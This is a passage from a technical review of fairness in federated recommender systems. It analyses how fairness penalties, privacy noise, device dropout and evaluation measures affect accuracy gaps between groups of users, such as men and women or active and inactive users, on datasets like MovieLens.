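However, some of that loss would occur even if the groups had identical tastes. Matrix factorisation doesn't fix the direction of its embeddings, because rotating every user and every film by the same angle leaves all the predictions unchanged. A user at (1, 2) and a film at (1.5, 1) give a prediction of 3.5. Rotated by 90 degrees, they become (−2, 1) and (−1, 1.5), and the prediction is still 3.5. Pairing the original user with the rotated film gives 2. The embeddings of two separately trained models can differ by such a rotation, and swapping them then changes the predictions. A useful check would be to split the users at random, train a model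 on each part and swap the embeddings. Only a larger loss than in this check would be evidence of different tastes.

### Negative examples

A system that learns from choices also needs negative examples, which are items the user didn't choose. Designers decide how many to use for each chosen item, and some will be wrong because users don't always dislike the items they didn't choose.

Xuan and colleagues tested seven ways of picking negative examples. On the three datasets with uneven activity, they found a gap between active and inactive users with all seven. Raising the number of negative examples per choice from 1 to 4, 8 and 16 usually improved average accuracy and consistently helped the most active quarter of users. The least active quarter sometimes gained less and sometimes did worse than with a single negative example. Xuan and colleagues suspect that a few negative examples are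 enough for someone with a short history, and that adding more mostly introduces errors.

They then set a different number of negative examples for each quarter. With matrix factorisation on the beauty products, the least active quarter got 1 negative example per choice, the next got 2 and the other two got 16. Compared with giving everyone 16, this kind of adjustment reduced the spread in recall by 3% on both MovieLens-1M and the beauty products, and by 23% on Book Crossing. Average accuracy rose slightly on all three. Negative examples thus account for little of the activity gap on MovieLens-1M. In a federated system, each device could set the number based on the length of its own user's history.

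### Privacy noise

The random noise that many federated systems add to uploads can also affect groups unequally. Yang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware Differentially Private Collaborative Filtering*, measured how such noise affected active and inactive users in a centralised recommender. They used shopping data from Amazon and Etsy and counted the most active 20% of users as active.

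On Etsy's home and living products, strong noise reduced NDCG@10 by 5% for active users (from 15.17% to 14.44%) and by 15% for inactive users (from 10.73% to 9.15%). Yang and colleagues say the gap grew by 15% to 20% across their four datasets, but in their detailed results it grew by 19% to 23% for matrix factorisation and 5% to 10% for a neural network.

Noise hurts users with short histories more because it has less chance to cancel out. If every interaction produces one noisy training step, the noise in the average step shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so it is about three times as large for a user with 20 interactions as for one with 200.

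Yang and colleagues add noise to the training of both user and item embeddings. A federated recommender that keeps the user embedding on the device needs noise only on the item embeddings, so inactive users may lose less than these figures suggest. When Na and colleagues tested this kind of noise in a federated system, HR@10 on MovieLens-1M fell from 73.5% to 72.6% at the strongest setting. They didn't report separate results for active and inactive users. If the whole loss had fallen on the least active quarter of users, their HR@10 would have dropped by about 3.6 percentage points.

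### Phones left out of training

Training on a phone takes memory, computing power and a good connection. Some services leave out phones that would slow the training down. Google's keyboard, for example, excludes devices with less than 2 GB of memory from its federated training. This can open a gap between groups if people with cheap phones have different tastes from everyone else.

Maeng, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Fair Federated Recommendation Learning*, looked for such differences in a recommender that serves billions of people. They sorted phones into three tiers by computing power and found that some values of an input important to recommendation quality were common on low-end phones and rare on the others. They then trained one model on everybody's data and another without the data from low-end phones. Leaving out that data reduced accuracy 17.6 times as much for owners of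 low-end phones as for the average user. The paper gives only this relative figure, not the absolute loss.

To study the problem on public data, Maeng and colleagues had to invent a device tier for each user. Earlier simulations had assigned tiers at random, so people with cheap phones had the same tastes, on average, as everyone else. Maeng and colleagues worked through the items from the most popular down. For each item, they drew a random probability for each of the three tiers and used these to assign a tier to each user who had clicked on the item and didn't yet have one. A single setting controls how uneven the probabilities are, and so how strongly tastes depend on the phone.

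They measured the relative change in accuracy for each phone tier and took the largest difference between any two tiers. On advertising data from the shopping site Taobao, leaving out low-end phones produced a difference of 1% to 2% when tiers were assigned at random. When users' tastes depended strongly on their phone tier, the difference was 29% with one model and 44% with another.

The problem hardly showed in overall accuracy. In one test, leaving out low-end phones reduced overall accuracy by 1.26%, although the difference between tiers was 22.4%. Letting low-end phones take part but send less precise numbers produced much smaller differences between tiers. This approach tended to hurt owners of better phones more, because the rounding errors degraded the shared embeddings.

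On MovieLens, the differences between tiers were about a tenth as large as on Taobao. Maeng and colleagues suggest that people agree more about which films are good than about which adverts are worth clicking. If so, MovieLens understates this risk for other services.

Dropout caused by users' devices is the cause most specific to federated training, since a centralised system can learn from anyone's clicks however old their phone is. Liu and colleagues dropped a tenth of users in each round and Kaur and colleagues about two thirds, but both chose them at random, so their experiments couldn't detect this effect.

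### Experiments that would separate the causes

Researchers could test whether the gap arises because men outnumber women by training on all 1,709 women in MovieLens-1M and a random 1,709 of the men, then repeating this with different samples of men. If the gap persists, the imbalance is not the whole explanation. They should report both groups' scores, because the gap could also close if the men's recommendations got worse with less data. Similarly, cutting everyone's history to the same length would test the effect of short histories.

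Training on women alone would show whether men's data help or harm them, and so whether separating the groups would be a mistake.

To isolate the effect of federated training, researchers would need to train the same model both centrally and across users' devices, with the same loss and weights, and compare the gaps between groups on held-out films once the two versions are equally accurate. They could then add made-up ratings, noise and missing phones one at a time. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Kaur and colleagues did this.

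The separate averages of Ding and colleagues come closest to training each group alone, and the improvement for both women and men suggests that training them together had hurt both groups. But separate averages also give the system twice as many numbers to describe each film, 32 for each gender. Comparing them with a single shared model that has 64 numbers per film would show how much of the improvement came from the extra numbers.

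## Does the penalty lower accuracy for the better-served group?

Ding and colleagues object that the equal-performance penalty lowers accuracy for the better-served group. Researchers could check this directly by training a recommender with and without the penalty and comparing that group's scores, but few papers report scores for each group. Most report the average over all users and the gap between the groups. Readers who also know the group sizes can calculate the better-served group's score from these numbers.

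### Recovering one group's score

Let $s$ be the worse-served group's share of all users. For a measure where higher is better:

$$\text{better-served score} = \text{overall score} + s \times \text{gap}$$

In the first section's example, the average NDCG@10 over all users was 0.372, and men scored 0.10 higher than women. Women are 28.3% of the users, so the men's score was 0.372 + 0.283 × 0.10 = 0.40. If a penalty narrows the gap to 0.08 and the average stays at 0.372, men score 0.394 and women 0.314, so men lose accuracy even though the average is unchanged. Men avoid a loss only if the average rises by at least 0.283 × 0.02, or about 0.006.

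Overall accuracy is a worse guide to the better-served group's loss when that group is small. If the most active 20% of users are better served, $s$ is 0.8. Narrowing the gap by 0.02 with no change in the overall score then lowers their score by 0.016, nearly three times the drop for the men.

### Why a cost is the default expectation

On the data used for training, the better-served group pays whenever the penalty narrows the gap, provided that training finds the best solution and the group stays ahead. Plain training already finds the lowest possible average loss, so no penalised model can have a lower one. The penalised model also can't have a wider gap than the plain model, because the plain model would then beat it on both parts of the penalised loss. For losses, the formula becomes:

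$$\text{better-served loss} = \text{overall loss} - s \times \text{gap}$$

If the overall loss is the same or higher and the gap is narrower, the better-served group's loss must be higher.

This rule can fail for films the model has not trained on. A model may fit its training data too closely and learn quirks that don't recur, and a penalty that prevents this can improve predictions for everyone, an effect called regularisation. The rule may also fail if engineers stop training before either model has reached its best solution. In F2MF and F2PGNN, it may fail because their gradient scale only approximates the penalty's true gradient.

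### F2MF: small changes below the threshold

In their tests of F2MF, Liu and colleagues stopped each run when its accuracy on a validation set levelled off and kept the most accurate version. With users grouped by activity, overall accuracy peaked near $\lambda$ = 0 on MovieLens-1M and was less sensitive to $\lambda$ on Amazon film reviews. Accuracy changed sharply only above the threshold where the scales begin to flip back and forth.

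In their centralised version, the best $\lambda$ on MovieLens-1M was about −0.3 for lists of ten and +0.3 for lists of fifty. On the Amazon data it was about 0. A small penalty therefore doesn't always reduce overall accuracy. Negative values of $\lambda$ widened the gap by up to 50% but did not always improve accuracy.

Liu and colleagues plot each group's F1 and recall for MovieLens-1M but don't tabulate the values. With users grouped by gender, raising $\lambda$ up to the threshold narrowed the gap between the groups on every measure. Wherever overall accuracy did not also rise, the better-served gender must have lost accuracy.

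That loss was probably small, because the federated model's gap was already close to zero. If the overall score doesn't fall, closing a gap completely lowers the better-served group's score by at most $s$ times the gap. For men on MovieLens-1M and a gap of 0.02, the score would fall by at most 0.006.

### F2PGNN: both groups lose on one dataset and gain on the other

Agrawal and colleagues report the overall error and the gap at five values of $\lambda$, but not each group's error as $\lambda$ rises. For gender, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.9 had opposite effects on the two MovieLens datasets.

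| Dataset | RMSE, $\lambda$ = 0 | RMSE, $\lambda$ = 0.9 | Gap, $\lambda$ = 0 | Gap, $\lambda$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 1.2444 | 1.2758 | 0.0539 | 0.0491 |
| MovieLens-1M | 1.2118 | 1.1831 | 0.0420 | 0.0367 |

On MovieLens-100K, the overall error rose by 0.0314 and the gap between the groups narrowed by 0.0048. If the same group remained better served, the two groups' changes in error differ by 0.0048. The overall change is an average of the two, so it lies between them. Each group's error therefore rose by at least 0.0314 − 0.0048 = 0.0266, whatever the group sizes.

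On MovieLens-1M, the overall error fell by 0.0287 and the gap narrowed by 0.0053, so each group's error fell by at least 0.0234. The same group probably had the lower error throughout, because the gap shrank in small, regular steps across all five settings and never came close to zero.

Assuming that men were ahead, as they were in the rating experiments of Kaur and colleagues, the group errors work out as follows.

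| Dataset | Group | RMSE, $\lambda$ = 0 | RMSE, $\lambda$ = 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | Men | 1.229 | 1.262 | +0.033 |
| MovieLens-100K | Women | 1.283 | 1.311 | +0.028 |
| MovieLens-1M | Men | 1.200 | 1.173 | −0.027 |
| MovieLens-1M | Women | 1.242 | 1.209 | −0.033 |

The MovieLens-100K result is a case of levelling down, because both groups did worse with the penalty and the gap narrowed only because men lost slightly more than women. On MovieLens-1M both groups gained, and women gained slightly more. Agrawal and colleagues found the same patterns at the other values they tested, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

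When MovieLens-1M users were grouped by activity, the penalty reduced the overall error from 1.1927 to 1.1641 and the gap between groups from 0.0724 to 0.0379. The better-served group would have lost accuracy only if the other group made up more than 83% of users. If the better-served group was the most active 20%, its error stayed almost the same and nearly all the improvement went to the other 80%. This was the penalty's best result in these tests, because it nearly halved the gap with no visible loss of accuracy.

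### How much of the gain comes from the graph

Agrawal and colleagues report that F2PGNN had 1.12% to 15.9% lower error than F2MF, except on the Amazon data. The two methods differ in both the model and the penalty, and the table separates these changes.

| Data and grouping | F2MF, $\lambda$ = 0 | F2PGNN, $\lambda$ = 0 | F2PGNN, $\lambda$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K, gender | 1.5801 | 1.2444 | 1.2758 |
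| MovieLens-100K, activity | 1.5397 | 1.2478 | 1.2470 |
| MovieLens-1M, gender | 1.2425 | 1.2118 | 1.1831 |
| MovieLens-1M, activity | 1.2663 | 1.1927 | 1.1641 |
| Amazon films, activity | 1.0968 | 1.1889 | 1.1788 |

On MovieLens-100K, the graph model accounted for the whole improvement, and with gender groups the penalty reversed about a tenth of it. On MovieLens-1M with gender groups, the graph model and the penalty each reduced the error by about 0.03. On the Amazon data, the graph model was less accurate than F2MF, and the penalty recovered about a tenth of the difference.

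Agrawal and colleagues attribute the penalty's gains on MovieLens-1M and Amazon to regularisation, but they did not test the simpler explanation that the penalty shortens the shared model's training steps. If men are ahead, the scales at $\lambda$ = 0.9 are 0.1 for men and 1.9 for women, which makes the average step about 40% shorter. Shorter steps can help a model that has been overshooting, though they can hurt one that hasn't finished learning. Plain training with a smaller step size would show whether the gain has anything to do with fairness.

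With the penalty off, the grouping has no effect on training, so the gender and activity rows for a dataset should match. They differ by 0.019 for F2PGNN on MovieLens-1M and by 0.040 for F2MF on MovieLens-100K, so differences in settings or random starting points changed the error by about as much as the penalty did.

The errors are also very large. F2PGNN's best RMSE on MovieLens-1M is 1.16, while giving every film the average rating would produce about 1.12 over the whole dataset. These tests show how the penalty affects a poorly fitted model, and a well-fitted one might respond differently.

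### Plain averaging, the penalty and separate averages compared

Ding and colleagues compared plain federated matrix factorisation with F2MF and their own method, PPOA, which uses separate averages for men and women. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for F2MF and averaged five runs. The table shows the gaps between men and women.

| Dataset | Measure | Plain | F2MF | PPOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | HR@10 | 0.0128 | 0.0078 | 0.0316 |
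| MovieLens-100K | NDCG@10 | 0.0011 | 0.0023 | 0.0051 |
| MovieLens-1M | HR@10 | 0.0429 | 0.0264 | 0.0165 |
| MovieLens-1M | NDCG@10 | 0.0234 | 0.0177 | 0.0110 |
| Foursquare | HR@10 | 0.0564 | 0.0207 | 0.0038 |
| Foursquare | NDCG@10 | 0.0209 | 0.0060 | 0.0010 |

The penalty narrowed the gap in five of the six comparisons. On MovieLens-1M it removed 38% of the HR@10 gap and 24% of the NDCG@10 gap. PPOA removed 62% and 53%, and on Foursquare it removed more than 90% of both gaps. Ding and colleagues tried only one value of $\lambda$, so F2MF might have done better or worse with a different weight.

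On MovieLens-100K, PPOA had the best recommendations and the widest gaps between groups. Its NDCG@10 was 0.2243 for women and 0.2192 for men, compared with 0.2072 and 0.2061 under plain averaging. Both groups' scores rose, but women's rose more, which widened their already slight lead.

F2MF came last for both women and men on that measure, behind plain averaging in second place, so the penalty made recommendations worse for both groups on this dataset. The NDCG@10 gap between the groups also widened, from 0.0011 under plain averaging to 0.0023 under F2MF, but both gaps are tiny and the change could be statistical noise.

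Ding and colleagues found that PPOA scored best for both women and men on all three datasets. It was therefore more accurate for both groups than the model trained with the penalty, although it needs twice as many numbers per film.

### Lower in the end, or only slower?

Ding and colleagues say that F2MF typically learns more slowly, citing men on both MovieLens datasets as examples. This would be a minor drawback if men caught up later, but whether they do depends on which part of the model the gradient scale affects.

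A user embedding slowed by the penalty can catch up completely. Suppose a man's embedding closes 10% of the remaining distance to its best position in each round of plain training, and 5% when the penalty halves its steps. If the item embeddings stay fixed, 12% of the distance remains after 20 rounds of plain training, compared with 36% under the penalty. After 100 rounds, less than 1% remains in either case. The best position is the same with or without the penalty, because halving a gradient doesn't change where it becomes zero.

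More training can't undo the effect on item embeddings. The scale gives women more of the total weight, and while it does, training converges to different embeddings than it would without the scale.

The published comparison doesn't separate these effects. Ding and colleagues compared the three systems' embeddings after the same number of rounds. If they also scored the recommendations then, some of the men's lower score under F2MF came from slower learning and would have disappeared with more training. Liu and colleagues trained until accuracy levelled off, which is a fairer test of the final result, but they don't report separate scores for men and women. Plotting each group's score by round until both levelled off would separate the effects.

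### RS-FairFRS: better on both measures, with extra data

Kaur and colleagues report that their system, RS-FairFRS, reduced the gap by about 40% and improved overall accuracy as well. Its small server dataset comes from users who take no part in the federated training. Each round works as follows:

1. The server trains a matrix factorisation model on its own data, with a penalty on the difference between the groups' squared errors. This produces a "fair" set of item embeddings.
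2. The server sends the devices these fair embeddings together with the ordinary averaged ones.
3. Each device trains on its own user's ratings, with an extra term that pulls its item embeddings towards the fair ones:

$$\min\ L_{\text{rec}} + \eta\,\lVert V_{\text{fair}} - V\rVert^2$$

Here $V$ is the device's copy of the item embeddings, $V_{\text{fair}}$ is the fair set and $\eta$ sets the strength of the pull. Only the server needs gender or age data, and only for the people in its own dataset.

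Kaur and colleagues plot the gap against the overall error but don't report each group's error after the correction. Before the correction, men's and women's squared errors on MovieLens-1M differed by about 0.051. By the recovery formula, cutting this difference by 40% would leave men no worse off if the overall RMSE fell from 0.899 to 0.896. For age groups, a fall of less than 0.002 would be enough to protect adults, because minors are only 4% of the users. Small gains in overall accuracy could therefore keep the majority group from losing accuracy.

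The source of the gain is less clear. Kaur and colleagues credit the two-part training on the devices and the penalty on the server, which reduces prediction error along with the gap. But the server also learns from ratings that the ordinary federated system never uses. Kaur and colleagues didn't test a version with the same server data and no fairness penalty, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the data alone.

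Server data equal to 20% of the dataset gave a smaller gap between groups than 100% did, which the RS-FairFRS paper attributes to outliers in the full set. Keeping only a quarter of each server user's ratings still reduced bias. On MovieLens-100K with gender groups, ordinary centralised matrix factorisation did slightly better than RS-FairFRS on both the gap and accuracy.

### Re-ranking: a clear loss for active users

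Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation*, give full results for each group, although their system is centralised and uses no training penalty. They take a finished recommender's long list for each user and choose ten items from it. The choice maximises the total of the predicted scores, subject to a limit $\varepsilon$ on the gap between groups:

$$\max_{W}\ \sum_{u,i} W_{ui}\,S_{ui} \qquad \text{subject to}\qquad \text{gap}(W) \le \varepsilon,\quad \sum_i W_{ui} = 10$$

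$S_{ui}$ is the predicted score of item $i$ for user $u$, and $W_{ui}$ is 1 if the item is on the list and 0 otherwise. The gap is measured in F1@10.

They tested four recommenders on three sets of Amazon purchases: beauty products, groceries and health products. They treated the top 5% of users as the better-served group and ranked users in three ways: by number of interactions, total spending and the most expensive item bought. With a neural recommender on groceries and users ranked by interactions, the results were:

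| | NDCG@10 before | NDCG@10 after |
|---|---|---|
| Active users | 68.3% | 50.0% |
| Everyone else | 36.1% | 39.2% |
| All users | 38.9% | 40.1% |

In all 36 combinations of dataset, recommender and grouping, the better-served group's NDCG@10 fell by between 9% and 37%, while everyone else's rose and the overall score went up. Li, Chen and colleagues point out that the other users' total gain exceeds the better-served group's total loss because there are so many of them. Tightening the limit lowered the active users' NDCG@10 further, and with $\varepsilon$ = 0 it fell below everyone else's.

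The active users' loss is harder to justify when it comes from re-ranking than when it comes from a training penalty. Re-ranking builds each user's new list from that user's own candidates, so the less active users could have had their better lists while the active users kept theirs. The active users' loss is therefore levelling down, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell define it. A training penalty could turn one group's loss into another's gain, because both groups share the item embeddings.

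The size of the gain for less active users is also doubtful. F1@10 depends on which items people later choose, which a live service doesn't know when it makes the list. It would have to estimate F1@10 from past choices, and its lists would improve less if those estimates were poor.

### Trade-offs in federated classification

Research on federated classifiers, which sort people or images into categories, has measured the trade-off more often. These classifiers usually have a different fairness target, such as demographic parity, which requires the model to give a favourable prediction to the same share of each group, whether or not its predictions are equally accurate.

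Demographic parity, which requires a model to predict an outcome at the same rate for each group, can reduce accuracy even for a perfect model. Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of an equally large group will repay a loan early. A perfect model identifies exactly those people. To predict early repayment for 30% of each group, it would have to be wrong about at least a tenth of the people in both. Equal accuracy doesn't require these errors, because a perfect model is equally accurate for both groups. The accuracy lost under demographic parity is therefore a poor guide to how much an equal-performance penalty would reduce accuracy.

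*FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) adjusts a classifier to keep the gap between groups within chosen limits, both across all clients and within each one. Each client holds many people's records, unlike the single-user devices in a federated recommender. The experiments use data on criminal reoffending (Compas), income (Adult), celebrity photographs (CelebA) and a Brazilian school exam (ENEM). The table compares plain federated averaging with the version of FedFACT that corrects a trained model's predictions and limits both kinds of gap.

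| Dataset | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, FedFACT | Gap, plain | Gap, FedFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 69.7% | 67.3% | 0.277 | 0.014 |
| Adult | 84.5% | 82.7% | 0.177 | 0.013 |
| CelebA | 89.1% | 87.1% | 0.144 | 0.009 |
| ENEM | 72.5% | 71.2% | 0.216 | 0.006 |

Removing more than 90% of the gap lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. The choice of method affected accuracy as much as the target did. On Compas, the version of FedFACT that intervenes during training reached 61.2% accuracy, and four earlier methods scored between 56.5% and 59.9%, with gaps of 0.065 to 0.101. Loosening the limits on FedFACT's corrected predictions raised accuracy on Compas by 0.7 points but widened the gap from 0.014 to 0.065.

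Other results vary just as widely. In *AFed* (2025), two rival methods cut the gap by two thirds, but one lost more than 10% of its accuracy and the other more than 20%. The two AFed variants were more accurate than plain averaging, probably because a generator gives each client useful information about everyone's data. Extra information could also explain the accuracy gain in RS-FairFRS. *OursFed* (Xin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28.61% improvement in group fairness for a trade-off of at most 2.7% against the best earlier methods.

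FedFACT's accuracy figures are averages over everyone, so they don't show whether the better-served group lost accuracy. An overall loss of two points could fall on one group or on both.

### When to expect a cost

A cost is likely when the groups want different things from the same number. Suppose a film has a single shared value $x$, the best value for men is $a$ and the best for women is $b$. Each group's loss is the squared distance from its best value, and $d$ is the distance between $a$ and $b$. If women have a share $w$ of the total weight, training settles at $x = (1-w)a + wb$, and the losses are:

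$$L_{\text{men}} = w^2 d^2 \qquad\qquad L_{\text{women}} = (1-w)^2 d^2$$

In plain training on MovieLens-1M, women have 28% of the weight, and the loss is 0.08$d^2$ for men and 0.51$d^2$ for women, where $d$ is the distance between the two groups' tastes. Equalizing the losses requires equal weights, which give both groups a loss of 0.25$d^2$. This triples men's loss and raises the average over all users from 0.20$d^2$ to 0.25$d^2$. Both increases are proportional to $d^2$, so they would be a quarter as large if the groups' tastes were half as far apart, and zero if their tastes were identical.

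Longer embeddings reduce this conflict. With two values per film, the model could store $a$ in one and $b$ in the other, and neither group would lose accuracy. The federated results above don't include the penalty's effect at different embedding lengths.

A large $\lambda$ raises the cost in any model with such a conflict. Strong fairness weights also reduced accuracy in CPFR, the contribution-based system.

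The penalty is less likely to lower accuracy for the better-served group when plain training has left room for improvement. It can then act as regularisation, which is how Agrawal and colleagues explain their MovieLens-1M results. Giving women's uploads more weight can also help men, because it improves the embeddings of films that women rate more often than men do, and therefore the recommendations for men who like those films. *Friends in Unexpected Places* (2024) suggests two reasons why fairness and accuracy can improve together in federated classifiers. Collaboration gives each client more varied data, and on some clients the changes that make a model more accurate also make it fairer.

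## Do equal scores mean equally good recommendations?

Two groups of users can score equally on one measure and very differently on another. The equal-performance penalty equalises training losses rather than the quality of the recommendation lists users see. When Liu and colleagues raised $\lambda$, the gaps in F1 and recall narrowed between men and women, but between active and inactive users some narrowed and others widened. Across age bands the gaps narrowed fairly consistently, but by less than 10%. They conclude that it is hard to find one fairness measure that agrees with all the others.

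The paper doesn't explain why activity groups behave differently, but its test procedure suggests a reason. The procedure hides the last tenth of each user's history, so someone with 500 ratings has 50 hidden films and someone with 20 ratings has two. A list of ten recommendations could therefore contain ten of the first user's hidden films, but at most two of the second's.

| | Active user | Inactive user |
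|---|---|---|
| Hidden films | 50 | 2 |
| Hidden films on the list | 5 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Recall | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The two users have equal F1 scores, but the active user has five times the precision and the inactive user has five times the recall. No training method could equalise all three measures. Men and women in MovieLens-1M have histories of similar length, so the measures are less likely to conflict when comparing them.

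Smaller errors in predicted ratings also don't always mean a better recommendation list. Agrawal and colleagues define fairness by the quality of the list, but measure the gap in rating errors. Suppose two people each gave one film 5 stars and another 4. The model predicts 4 and 3 for the first person, which is a full star too low both times but ranks the films correctly. It predicts 4.4 and 4.5 for the second person, which gives a lower RMSE but a worse list, because the wrong film is on top.

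### Absolute, relative and signed gaps

Even with a single measure of quality, researchers have to choose how to express the difference between two groups. The table gives invented NDCG@10 scores for a starting model and three possible replacements.

| | Men | Women | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% | +0.10 |
| Model A | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 33% | +0.08 |
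| Model B | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 23% | +0.11 |
| Model C | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 29% | −0.12 |

Model A has the smallest absolute gap, although it is much worse for everyone. Model B has the smallest relative gap and is better for both groups than the starting model, but its absolute gap is wider. Model C ranks as fairest if researchers keep the gap's sign and treat lower values as fairer, although it has the widest absolute gap of the four.

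Absolute and relative measures also disagree on real data. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as recommenders, each with two kinds of prompt, in *Stairway to Fairness*. On music data, one version of Qwen2.5 had the smallest standard deviation between user groups of all eight, at 0.091, compared with 0.130 for a version of GLM-4. But Qwen2.5 was less equal on the Gini index, which divides the differences by the average score. It scored 0.298 and GLM-4 scored 0.139, where 0 means perfect equality. Qwen2.5 had the smaller absolute spread partly because it was much worse overall, with an average NDCG@10 of 0.198 against 0.463 for GLM-4.

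The signed measure comes from *Towards Fairness in Provably Communication-Efficient Federated Recommender Systems*. Applied to the paper's printed errors for minors and adults on MovieLens-100K, it gives about 0.78 − 0.92 = −0.13, which counts as the fairest of the four comparisons even though it is the second widest gap in absolute terms. Those two errors are probably swapped in the paper, but the measure would still rate a gap as fairer the more it favors the smaller group. The server's training loss contains the same signed term, so the loss can keep falling as the smaller group's error drops further below the larger group's.

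Averaging over films can also hide unfairness. If a model overrates a film by half a star for women and underrates it by half a star for men, the errors are the same size for both groups, but the model recommends the film too often to women and too rarely to men. *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences* (2017) proposes four measures of unequal errors and trains a separate model on MovieLens-1M to minimise each one. Prediction error did not rise significantly, and each model did best on the measure it was trained for, so none was best on all four.

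### How much of a gap is chance

A test with one hidden film per user is partly a lottery. Two equally well-served people can get a hit and a miss, and a group's average depends on how many of its members were lucky. If a share $p$ of users get a hit, and the groups have $n_m$ men and $n_w$ women, the standard error of the gap in HR@10 is:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_m}+\frac{1}{n_w}\right)}$$

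Ding and colleagues report an NDCG@10 of about 0.21 on MovieLens-100K, which suggests a hit ratio near 0.4, so $p(1-p)$ is about 0.24. For the 670 men and 273 women in MovieLens-100K, the bracket is 0.00516 and the standard error is 0.035. For the 4,331 men and 1,709 women in MovieLens-1M, the bracket is 0.00082 and the standard error is 0.014. Any hit ratio from 0.3 to 0.7 gives nearly the same standard errors.

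Dividing the HR@10 gaps that Ding and colleagues published by these standard errors gives the following.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | F2MF | PPOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| MovieLens-1M | 3.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

By convention, a gap must be about two standard errors wide before chance is an unlikely explanation. Only the gap under plain averaging on MovieLens-1M is clearly wider than that. None of the three gaps on MovieLens-100K is close to that width, so we can conclude very little from PPOA having the widest gap there. The Foursquare data have only 899 users. Even if half were women, the standard error at the same hit ratio would be 0.033, and the widest gap, 0.0564, would be 1.7 standard errors.

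The same is broadly true of the NDCG@10 gaps. At this level of accuracy, a single user's score has a standard deviation of roughly 0.28, so the standard error of a gap is about 0.020 on MovieLens-100K and 0.008 on MovieLens-1M. The three gaps on MovieLens-100K are all below 0.006, well within one standard error.

Taking the absolute value adds to the problem, because chance differences in either direction then count as unfairness. If men and women were served equally well, the average absolute gap in HR@10 would still be 0.8 standard errors, or 0.028 on MovieLens-100K and 0.011 on MovieLens-1M. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* that common measures of group differences exaggerate those differences in this way, most of all when some groups are small. They warn that a company could see a gap that isn't there, retrain its model to remove it and make the model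 worse for everyone.

Their remedy starts from the variance of the group scores and subtracts the part that chance would produce. With two groups, this amounts to:

$$\text{corrected gap}^2 = \text{observed gap}^2 - \text{SE}^2$$

On MovieLens-1M the corrected HR@10 gaps are 0.041 for plain averaging, 0.022 for F2MF and 0.009 for PPOA. Both fairness methods therefore look somewhat better than in the published figures, although the corrected gaps are uncertain. On MovieLens-100K the right-hand side is negative for all three systems, so there is no sign of a gap to correct.

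Bootstrapping, which recalculates a measure on many random resamples of the users, is a common way to estimate the margin of error on such a measure. Lum and colleagues found that this also misleads, because resampling adds more noise, which pushes the measure up further. They propose a version of their estimator that corrects for both sources of noise. When they used it on a standard dataset about people's incomes, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant no longer were.

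### Paired tests and repeated runs

The difference between two systems' gaps is easier to measure than one system's gap, because researchers can test both systems on the same users and the same hidden films. Only users whose result differs between the systems then add noise. If a tenth of MovieLens-1M users get a hit from one system and a miss from the other, the standard error of the change in the gap is √(0.1 × 0.00082) = 0.009, compared with 0.020 if the systems had been tested on different people.

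On that assumption, PPOA's 0.026 reduction in the HR@10 gap would be 2.9 standard errors, which is fairly convincing, and F2MF's 0.0165 reduction would be 1.8, which is borderline. Ding and colleagues don't report how many users' results changed, so the true figures could be higher or lower. Anyone with the per-user results could run the paired test in minutes.

Ding and colleagues averaged five runs but did not report the spread, which would show how much the results depend on the random starting embeddings. If every run hides the same film, adding runs doesn't reduce how much the results depend on which film was hidden, but hiding a different one each time would help.

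Neither change adds users. MovieLens-100K would need about 30 times as many users, or roughly 28,500, for its gap of 0.0128 to reach two standard errors. Comparing age groups is harder still. With a hit ratio of 0.4, the standard error of a gap between adults and minors would be 0.034 on MovieLens-1M and 0.069 on MovieLens-100K, which has 54 minors.

### Equal groups, unequal individuals

Two groups with the same average score can each contain people who get excellent recommendations and people who get useless ones. Rampisela and colleagues studied how often this happens, using the same measures for groups and individuals. Earlier studies had mostly used different measures for the two, which made the results hard to compare.

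Their eight recommenders were four language models of similar size, each used with two prompts, one giving only a person's history and the other adding three personal attributes. They tested them on film ratings, job applications and music listening, and formed groups from every combination of the attributes. For films, the attributes were gender, age and whether the person worked. They also report similar results for two conventional recommenders. None of the language model systems were federated, but the question of what a group average hides applies to federated systems too.

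The table shows their results for GLM-4 with the history-only prompt. The last row follows from the hit ratios they report.

| | Films (MovieLens-1M) | Jobs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users tested | 620 | 523 | 16,611 |
| Groups | 12 | 36 | 29 |
| Median group size | 31 | 7 | 59 |
| Gini index between groups | 0.130 | 0.828 | 0.162 |
| Gini index between individuals | 0.705 | 0.956 | 0.462 |
| Users without a single hit | 62% | 95% | 34% |

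Rampisela and colleagues found that film and music recommendations were fairly even between groups but much less even between individuals. Inequality within groups was almost as high as inequality across all individuals, no matter how they grouped users. None of the individual measures reliably ranked the eight recommenders in the same order as a group measure, so the researchers advise checking both kinds of measure. They also suggest adding a term for inequality within groups to the training loss.

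In an extreme pair of groups from the music data, one group of 11 people had an average NDCG@10 of 0.546 and the other, of 901 people, had an average of 0.471. The Gini index was 0.037 between the two groups and 0.446 between the 912 individuals.

Part of this contrast is arithmetic. The Gini index can't be lower than the share of people who score zero, so users without a hit account for 0.62 of the 0.705 for films. Many of them may have been unlucky rather than badly served. Averaging over a group cancels much of that luck, so group scores will nearly always look more even than individual ones. The result shows that equal group averages are a poor guide to any one person's score, but not how much of the difference between people the recommender caused.

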